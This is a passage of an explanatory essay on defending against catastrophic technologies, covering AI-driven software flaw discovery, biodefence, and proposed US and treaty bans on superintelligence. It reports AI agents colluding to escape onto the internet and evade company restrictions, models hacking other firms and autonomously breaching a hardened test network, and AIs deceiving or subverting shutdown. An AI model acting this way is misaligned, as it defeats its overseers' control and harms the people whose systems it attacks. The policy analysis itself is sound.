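In biology, Bostrom wanted to fund vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective equipment, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay work on biological weapons. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build the weapons. But deciding whether a piece of research helps defenders or attackers is hard. The scientists who altered H5N1 thought they were helping defenders, while six members of the biosecurity board thought the results of one of the two experiments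 could soon help attackers. AI could also be classed as a technology to hurry or one to delay. Bostrom suggested that it might be better to have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology's risks. Someone who accepts that argument could use differential development as a reason to hurry AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a related programme called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He chose the name in response to "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants nearly all technology to develop faster. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin would fund infrastructure that survives wars and disasters. For biological defence, he favours air filtering, ultraviolet light, early detection and faster vaccines.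 For computer security, he wants better cryptography and software that can be mathematically proved correct. He also wants tools that help people judge what is true, such as crowd-written notes on misleading posts.

Buterin's proposals overlap a lot with Bostrom's list, but Buterin cares more about who controls the defence. He prefers defences that people can adopt themselves, since a powerful central protector might become the next threat. Joy had a similar fear that a shield made of nanomachines could attack what it should protect, but Buterin's concern is with a government. Decentralised defences can be slow to spread, though, because each owner of a building or a server has to decide to install them.

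Buterin does not treat defence as a complete answer to AI. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he discussed building a switch into AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The pause would be meant to give defenders time to catch up. He saw it as a stronger step to take if legal liability for AI's harms proved too weak.

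### The offence–defence balance

Whether defenders can catch up depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to counter a given attack. If stopping a $1 million missile takes $3 million of interceptors, a defender needs three times the attacker's budget. A rich country can afford that against a poor country, but not against one that is equally rich.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a few soldiers cannot guard a long border, so a small invading force can go round them. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, the invaders have no gap to go through. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected something similar when attackers and defenders both search software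 for flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. Attackers and defenders search separately and equally hard. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that the defenders have not fixed. The table shows how many usable flaws the attackers can expect to have.

| Searches by each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
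|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 52% | 25 | 39 |
| 22 | 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 44 | 99% | 1 | 50 |
| 66 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 50 |

If defenders fix everything they find, more searching helps attackers until each side knows about half of the flaws. After that it helps defenders, since there is hardly anything left that only an attacker knows. If defenders fix only half, the improvement never comes. In general, when each side finds a share p of N flaws and defenders fix a share f of theirs, attackers can use

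N × p × (1 − f × p)

This number peaks when p equals 1/(2f). If f is a half or less, the peak lies at or beyond the point where everyone has found everything, so extra searching never makes the program safer. Better search tools can help defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find.

The example assumes equal skill, treats all flaws as equally useful, and leaves out the new ones that programmers add every day. But it shows why counting discoveries is a poor way to judge who is winning.

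### The software record of 2026

AI made searching for software flaws much easier in 2026, which makes the year a good test of Kurzweil's comparison. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, recorded 48,150 for the whole of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who says AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

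If attackers still exploit 1.4 per cent of flaws, the number they exploit has roughly doubled with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. A steady share therefore does not show that defenders are keeping up.

Other counts also show attackers exploiting more flaws, but the rise is smaller. Published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, 2026 would end with about 210, an increase of two thirds.

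The share of published software flaws that are exploited is a doubtful measure, and Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of such flaws, deliberately does not calculate it. The number of published flaws has grown partly because a rule change lets more organisations file them, which has no bearing on attacks. If many of the extra flaws are trivial, the share could fall without people being any safer.

Official lists also miss attacks. In November VulnCheck published many newly found flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 providers. It then put decoy copies of the program online in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their listing. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, yet the government had not added any of the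 flaws to its list by 4 December. Publishing the flaws may have created one of Bostrom's attention hazards by showing attackers where to look before many clinics could install a fix.

Patches can have the same effect. Google's researchers told Greig that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and find the flaws they fix. A patch therefore protects everyone who installs it but helps attackers target those who haven't yet. Studying a vaccine, by contrast, doesn't usually help a virus infect the unvaccinated.

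Maintainers have fixed software flaws more slowly than researchers have found them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and partner companies access to its models to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the reported flaws had a recorded fix, whereas the example above requires more than half.

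That 4 per cent probably makes defenders look worse than they are. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the critical analysis that Poireault reports, found that Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the public record since September, so many maintainers had had little time to fix them. It also noted that Anthropic updates the record only occasionally. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the record covers only open-source software, so it leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. By the end of November the count had risen to 629 fixes among 5,087 flaws, or 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

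Most of the remaining delay comes from work that people do. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It now passes some of that checking to maintainers, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. VulnCheck argues that long delays also give other people time to find the same flaws. It counted 1,670 duplicates in November, up from two in September. Some of those other people could be attackers.

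Well-funded companies have coped better. Hinton reports that Microsoft's monthly updates covered about 100 flaws before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Both companies controlled the software they were repairing and could pay people to repair it.

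Kurzweil's immune system is therefore real, but his explanation for it is incomplete. Nobody regulates curl, yet Stenberg still has more reports than he can easily check. Defenders' speed also depends on money and on having one owner who can decide to act. The researchers quoted by Hinton expect discoveries to level off once AI has been through the existing code, much as in the lower rows of the table. If maintainers cannot keep up, many flaws known to attackers will still be unfixed by then.

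Defenders will also soon have less time to fix software flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and publish it after a fixed period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A shorter period pushes maintainers to fix flaws before attackers find them, but it leaves users exposed when maintainers can't fix them in time.

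For now, AI seems to help people find flaws more than exploit them, a VulnCheck researcher judged in July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A test that the UK government published in December gives reason to doubt that this will last. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

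Experts had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168. The previous model typically needed 43 hours and $429. An older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The head of the institute said it had expected the network to hold for much longer.

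The test shows that careful configuration alone no longer keeps the best models out, but not how they would fare against a company that actively defends itself. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards and that a setup error gave it a head start. Active defenders might make a large difference. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the earlier of the two models succeeded at only 52 per cent of tasks that involved evading detection, hardly better than its predecessor. Its attacks also failed against fully hardened targets.

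A company with access to such a model could spend the same $168 looking for holes in its own network. Kurzweil thought this kind of equal access to tools made the software immune system work. The company would still have to close the holes before someone else found them.

### Defences against an unknown pathogen

Some biological defences work against almost any pathogen, so people can install them before a new virus appears instead of racing to study it afterwards.

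Clean air is the simplest example. A filter removes airborne particles whether they carry influenza, measles or a pathogen from a laboratory. A home-made cleaner, with four or five filters taped to a household fan, costs roughly $100, so a city could put two in each of 10,000 classrooms for about $2 million. Far-UVC lamps can do more. Their ultraviolet light kills microbes in the air but hardly penetrates human skin. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested it in a room-sized chamber and found that it removed airborne bacteria as fast as 184 air changes an hour would, compared with the 12 or so that are usual in hospital isolation rooms.

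Results in ordinary buildings have been less impressive. A randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps for treating air in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found at most a modest drop in respiratory infections, perhaps because residents also caught them in places without the lamps. The main American society of ventilation engineers issued a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but building owners mostly decide whether to follow it. An owner pays the whole cost of clean air but gets only part of the benefit, because visitors who avoid infection in the building also avoid infecting people elsewhere. Without public money or building rules, owners will therefore install too little air-cleaning equipment.

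Early detection can also work without knowing the pathogen. Laboratories usually test sewage for a list of known diseases, but they can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for any sequence whose share is growing exponentially. If infections double every four days, noticing an outbreak when 0.1 per cent of people have caught the virus instead of 1 per cent means detecting it 3.3 doublings, or about 13 days, earlier. This broader method is still at the pilot stage, and it takes much more sequencing to find a rare virus. Even ordinary sewage testing has uncertain funding. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the US sewage-monitoring programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

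Thirteen days are useful only if people can act in that time. Health agencies could hand out masks, turn up ventilation and start work on a vaccine earlier, though thirteen days would not be enough to develop one.

Screening DNA orders makes a biological attack harder to prepare. Companies sell made-to-order DNA by post, and a careful seller compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks the customer. Sellers can do this without knowing who is planning an attack, as long as they know which sequences are dangerous. Free software makes screening cheap, and many of the largest sellers have screened voluntarily since 2009.

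Voluntary screening leaves gaps. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 shipped them. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that screen, but in May 2025, before all its requirements had taken effect, a presidential order called for the policy to be replaced.

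Light regulation, which Kurzweil prefers, does not work here. A company that screens has higher costs and sometimes turns customers away, and a rival that doesn't screen can take those customers. A rule that binds every seller removes the rival's advantage. Some defences will not be adopted everywhere without regulation, even though it can slow defenders down, as it does with new drugs.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they told the software's makers and spent months improving it. The updated programs caught on average 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team left the most sensitive details out of the paper and gave them to an independent body that checks each request for access. The American biosecurity board had wanted a similar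 arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2012 but could not find one.

In 2021 the White House published a plan for pandemic defences, including faster vaccines, better detection and protective equipment, costing $65 billion over seven to ten years. This was the closest response to Kurzweil's call for a programme like the Manhattan Project, but Congress funded only a small part of it. A lack of money and attention has held these defences back more than missing science has. Governments should begin with factories, buildings and trials, because these are the slow parts and AI will speed them up less than it speeds up design.

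### An AI more capable than its defenders

Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent machines to protect them from rogue nanotechnology. Each defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it counters. The last threat in this sequence is a rogue intelligence greater than people's own. Kurzweil concedes in chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that for this threat "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable".

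Instead, he hoped that AI would reflect human values once people had merged with it, "because it will be us", and thought an open society and a free market would give it the best values. This is a thin plan compared with the Manhattan Project he wanted against viruses, even though he considered AI the greater threat.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard attacked the plan as soon as the book appeared. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) asked which people Kurzweil meant by "us", and expected the rich and powerful to come first. He noted that people also build and control nuclear weapons, yet nobody concludes that a free market should handle them. He also thought Kurzweil was inconsistent, because Kurzweil had just joined Joy in asking for secrecy about the 1918 virus.

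Hibbard proposed instead that developers design AI that does not want to get round its safeguards, and that governments regulate AI to make sure developers do this. Some people will build AI that breaks the rules anyway, so he wanted society to put resources into compliant AIs that help detect and eliminate the others. He considered this very difficult but necessary, and argued that it applied Kurzweil's own advice on viruses and nanotechnology to AI.

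If most developers follow the proposal's rules, compliant AIs will have far more computers than rogue ones and can watch for attacks everywhere at once. The defenders would then match the attacker's intelligence and greatly outnumber it, which would remove Kurzweil's reason for despair.

But police AIs only work if someone first learns how to build a very capable AI that reliably wants to comply. Otherwise, they are part of the threat. Having many of them may not help, because copies of one model share the same flaws, and an argument or trick that corrupts one copy could corrupt them all. If self-improvement speeds up as it does in the fastest case of the growth model, a rogue AI with a lead of a few weeks could pull further ahead while the compliant ones wait for safety tests. An AI force able to find and destroy other AIs everywhere is also the kind of shield that Joy feared, one that could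 turn on the people it was supposed to protect.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make a broader case against relying on defence. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. They consider a world in which governments regulate AI lightly and powerful models eventually reach many people, including terrorists. Threats of retaliation will not deter an attacker who is willing to die, so defenders have to be able to block every kind of attack that could cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher call this "a very strong requirement" and doubt that defenders can meet it, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to stop.

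Even if each defence is reliable, there can be a large chance that at least one fails. If there are ten ways to cause a catastrophe and the defence against each has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Raising each defence to 99 per cent increases that to about 90 per cent. These figures may be too pessimistic, because they assume that the defences fail independently and that someone tries every method. But they cover only the methods that defenders have thought of, and an AI more capable than the defenders could find others.

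Barnett and Scher accept that defence could avoid some of the risks. Even a superior AI would need some way to do physical harm, and screening DNA orders and cleaning the air would make a biological attack, one of the most obvious ways, harder. Those defences would also help against people who misuse weaker AI, a danger that arises well before superintelligence. Supporters of d/acc and of a halt therefore agree about much of what to build now, but they disagree about whether anyone should go on to develop superintelligence while the defences are incomplete.

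## Prohibiting superintelligence

Some people who doubt that defences will be ready in time want the law to prohibit building superintelligence until it is safe. A public statement of October 2025, which drew tens of thousands of signatures, called for a prohibition lasting until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement did not specify how the ban would work, so whoever drafts one has to decide what to forbid, who will check compliance, and what will happen to violators.

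Deciding what to forbid is the hardest part, because a rule against superintelligence alone would take effect too late. Inspectors couldn't confirm that a system is able to overpower humanity until it exists, and by then they might be unable to switch it off. A workable ban therefore has to forbid something recognisable that comes earlier, such as a dangerous ability in a weaker system or a training run above a certain size. Any such rule will also forbid some harmless systems or training runs.

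### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 23 September (S.5493 in the Senate). The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines a system as superintelligent if the system outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

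The sponsors had begun with a wider definition. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at about the human level. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the wider definition, the ban might have covered a product already on sale.

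The bill also bans weaker systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Schlangen's article in Reason says the first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and also mentions hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sponsors' first announcement also proposed banning systems that could subvert shutdown commands. The ban applies to anyone who develops, possesses or funds such a system, and to companies that use it only internally.

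A separate rule would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations (FLOP) or more. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses systemic risks. The American pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would also monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

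Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the business. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer could therefore go to prison for ignoring a known risk that a model would have a forbidden trait.

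The sponsors' main reason for the bill is that companies are already losing control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. All three also promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but the sponsors argue that none has taken meaningful steps to back up the promise.

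These incidents are good evidence that voluntary promises are not enough. They support a pause better than a permanent ban, because they show that engineers cannot reliably control AI now, and that could change. Some people inside the industry want a ban anyway. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

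The same incidents strengthen the critics' main objection, that the bill may outlaw AI that people already use. Schlangen notes that, by the sponsors' own account, today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. The AI Security Institute's test in December, in which two OpenAI models broke into a hardened network, supports the sponsors' description. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Small models may remain legal, but the leading ones would probably become illegal to possess the day the ban took effect.

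Legislators could fix this by attaching a test and a passing score to each trait. For example, they might forbid a model that can break into a specified set of networks without help. The line would still be arbitrary, but a company could test whether a model crossed it. As the bill stands, regulators and courts would have to decide what counts as deceiving humans or greatly accelerating research, and prison sentences would depend on their decisions.

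Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't passed by then. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement alone. Even some people who want regulation have not fully supported the original bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed.

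### A draft treaty

An American law cannot stop development in other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed plan for a worldwide ban. Scher and Barnett, another member of the team, had earlier argued that defenders could not block every catastrophic attack. Their draft treaty would be led by the United States and China and would aim to include every country.

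The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that exist when the treaty begins would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can download many of those models, so governments cannot prevent people from using them, but they can try to prevent large improvements.

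Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting the number of operations used in training, which is easier to define and measure. They set the limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, to leave a margin for mistakes and for better algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have, as it made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

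To enforce a training limit, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Each government would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. It would also give the treaty's technical body a register of those chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and many large data centres could stay where they were. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could hide chips by declaring them broken.

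The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision format perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. An undeclared cluster of this size would therefore be too slow for most illegal training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

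Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This looks feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they require. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. Countries outside the treaty normally could not buy chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join.

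At the declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing AI services and not training forbidden models. They could install cameras, measure electricity use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster communication than running a finished model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

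The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, since cheaper training would gradually make the FLOP limits useless. The restrictions cover the design of more efficient chips, which would make data centres easier to hide, and methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Researchers could continue to work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. National agencies would enforce the rules. International officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could get asylum.

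An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. If it suspected a violation, it could order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council could punish a violation with closer monitoring, the loss of AI hardware or a call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could take "Protective Actions", which the draft justifies as self-defence and which could be pre-emptive. Scher and colleagues want such strong enforcement because a single failure could be irreversible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much good even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs outside it, but a ban on superintelligence might fail if even one country did the same.

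The draft requires every council member to agree to a challenge inspection, which is a weakness because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own intelligence operation and by giving both all the technical body's data. If American spies found a suspicious site in China and China refused an inspection, the United States would have to either accept the refusal or act outside the council.

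Another weakness has appeared since 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by being run, so inspectors could focus on training. Measurements that METR and OpenAI published in 2026 suggest that this is no longer true. A treaty signed now would also have to control what existing AI agents work on, and Scher and colleagues expected this to require more invasive measures.

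### Aguirre's higher caps

The physicist Anthony Aguirre cofounded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed looser limits. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit and somewhat above the largest training runs known that year. He would also cap how fast a model runs, at 10^20 operations a second, which is about the speed of 100,000 H100s at standard precision. A speed cap matters because a company can make a finished model more powerful by running it faster or running more copies.

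Aguirre mainly wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful AI tools that lack at least one of the three, and would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that have all three. He proposes building security features into chips, so that a chip would need regular authorisation to keep working.

| | The Act | The MIRI draft | Aguirre |
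|---|---|---|---|
| Training size at which the limit applies | 10^25 FLOP, during the pause | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| What else it restricts | Six precursor traits | Chips and some research | Running speed |
| Who checks | A new US department | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Governments, using secured chips |
| How long it lasts | Ban permanent, pause until rules are in place | Until superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades | Until governments agree to lift it |

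The limits differ by a factor of up to a thousand because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Society would give up much less under Aguirre's cap than under the MIRI limit, since developers could still train models as large as those of 2025. But the cap leaves a smaller safety margin if better algorithms make models of that size dangerous.

### Why a ban has to bind rivals

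A country that stops alone gives the others time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Cappelletti reports that the prospect of China continuing alone has been one of the main arguments against sweeping American restrictions. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

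A two-player game shows why this reasoning is hard to avoid. Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 20 to its rival. A world without superintelligence is worth 70 to each country, and a catastrophe is worth nothing to either. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, so a safe outcome is worth 60 to each on average. The table shows these values multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

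| What the countries do | 10% risk of catastrophe | 50% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 70 each | 70 each |
| One races while the other stops | 90 for the racer, 18 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 54 each | 30 each |

With a 10 per cent risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival stops, it gets 90 by racing and 70 by stopping. If its rival races, it gets 54 by racing and 18 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 54 each, although each would get 70 if both stopped.

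If the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, a country whose rival has stopped gets 70 by stopping too and only 50 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. On these numbers, that is true whenever the risk exceeds 30 per cent. But fear of catastrophe alone does not guarantee that both will stop, because a country that expects its rival to race still gets 30 by racing and only 10 by stopping. Each needs to believe that the other will stop. A country that expects its rival to race should stay out only if its own entry would raise the risk from 50 per cent to more than 83.

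Both governments also have to take the danger seriously. If one puts the risk at 50 per cent and the other at 10, the second will race regardless, and the first will then prefer to race as well. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade leaders to stop. It is enough if they consider extinction much worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe counts as −300 instead of zero, racing alone at a 10 per cent risk is worth 60, less than the 70 from a joint stop.

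Verification can make stopping the better choice even for governments that are not very afraid. Suppose that both countries agree to stop, one cheats, and inspectors have a probability d of discovering this in time for the other to rejoin the race. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the cheat can expect

90 × (1 − d) + 54 × d

This is less than 70 when d is above 56 per cent. Punishment lowers the detection rate the agreement needs. If sanctions or the loss of chips cut a detected cheat's payoff from 54 to 30, inspectors need to catch only a little more than a third of violations. Imperfect verification can therefore keep both countries in the agreement, although each undetected violation would still risk catastrophe.

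The numbers are invented, and real governments face more than two choices, but the model shows what a treaty has to do. Inspectors also have to detect cheating within the breakout time, the arms-control term for how long a violator needs to succeed. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and chip factories, which might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

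Sanders and Casar would pause American development without waiting for a treaty, though their bill would require the government to seek one. Sanders cited the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can reach such deals. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that week. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which would be a first step towards the verification that the game requires.

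### The plans of 1946

The attempt to prevent the nuclear arms race before it began is a closer precedent for a ban on superintelligence than the negotiations between Reagan and Gorbachev, which took place after their countries had built huge arsenals. Joy's essay cited that attempt as an early case of relinquishment.

In March 1946 a group of American experts led by David Lilienthal, whose most influential scientist was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished a report for a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson. The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a system in which countries would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check. Civilian and military programmes both need uranium mines and enrichment plants, so inspectors would have to judge what each country intended to do with them.

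The report proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous activities, from mining uranium to producing plutonium. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and would have plants on theirs.

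The MIRI draft uses the same idea in a weaker form. A large cluster of AI chips outside a declared facility would be a violation whatever its owner used it for. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. But it leaves the chips with their owners, so inspectors still have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work inside each data centre.

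President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first outlaw and destroy their bombs and then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

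Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

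Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but they may not have decided the outcome. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet government would probably have rejected any plan that opened the country to foreign inspectors.

A ban on superintelligence would avoid one of these problems, because neither country has a superintelligence to give up, though Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice the United States' lead in AI. Satellites and other surveillance also let each side see much more of the other's territory than it could in 1946. Negotiators would still have to decide whether a great power can veto its own punishment. Baruch refused to allow this, and the talks failed. The MIRI draft gives both great powers a veto, which makes the treaty easier to sign but harder to enforce against either of them.

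### Limits short of a permanent ban

The heads of the leading AI companies had shown little interest in a ban, but on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, but laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

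Unlike the Act, this would put no ability off limits forever. It also differs from the MIRI draft, which would set a limit that dozens of models had already passed by 2025 and could keep it there for decades. If the evidence about safeguards were reliable, rising ceilings could produce a soft landing, since capabilities could not advance ahead of safety. But the companies would need someone independent to judge the evidence, and each would have a commercial interest in a generous judgement. An agreement among laboratories would also bind only those that joined.

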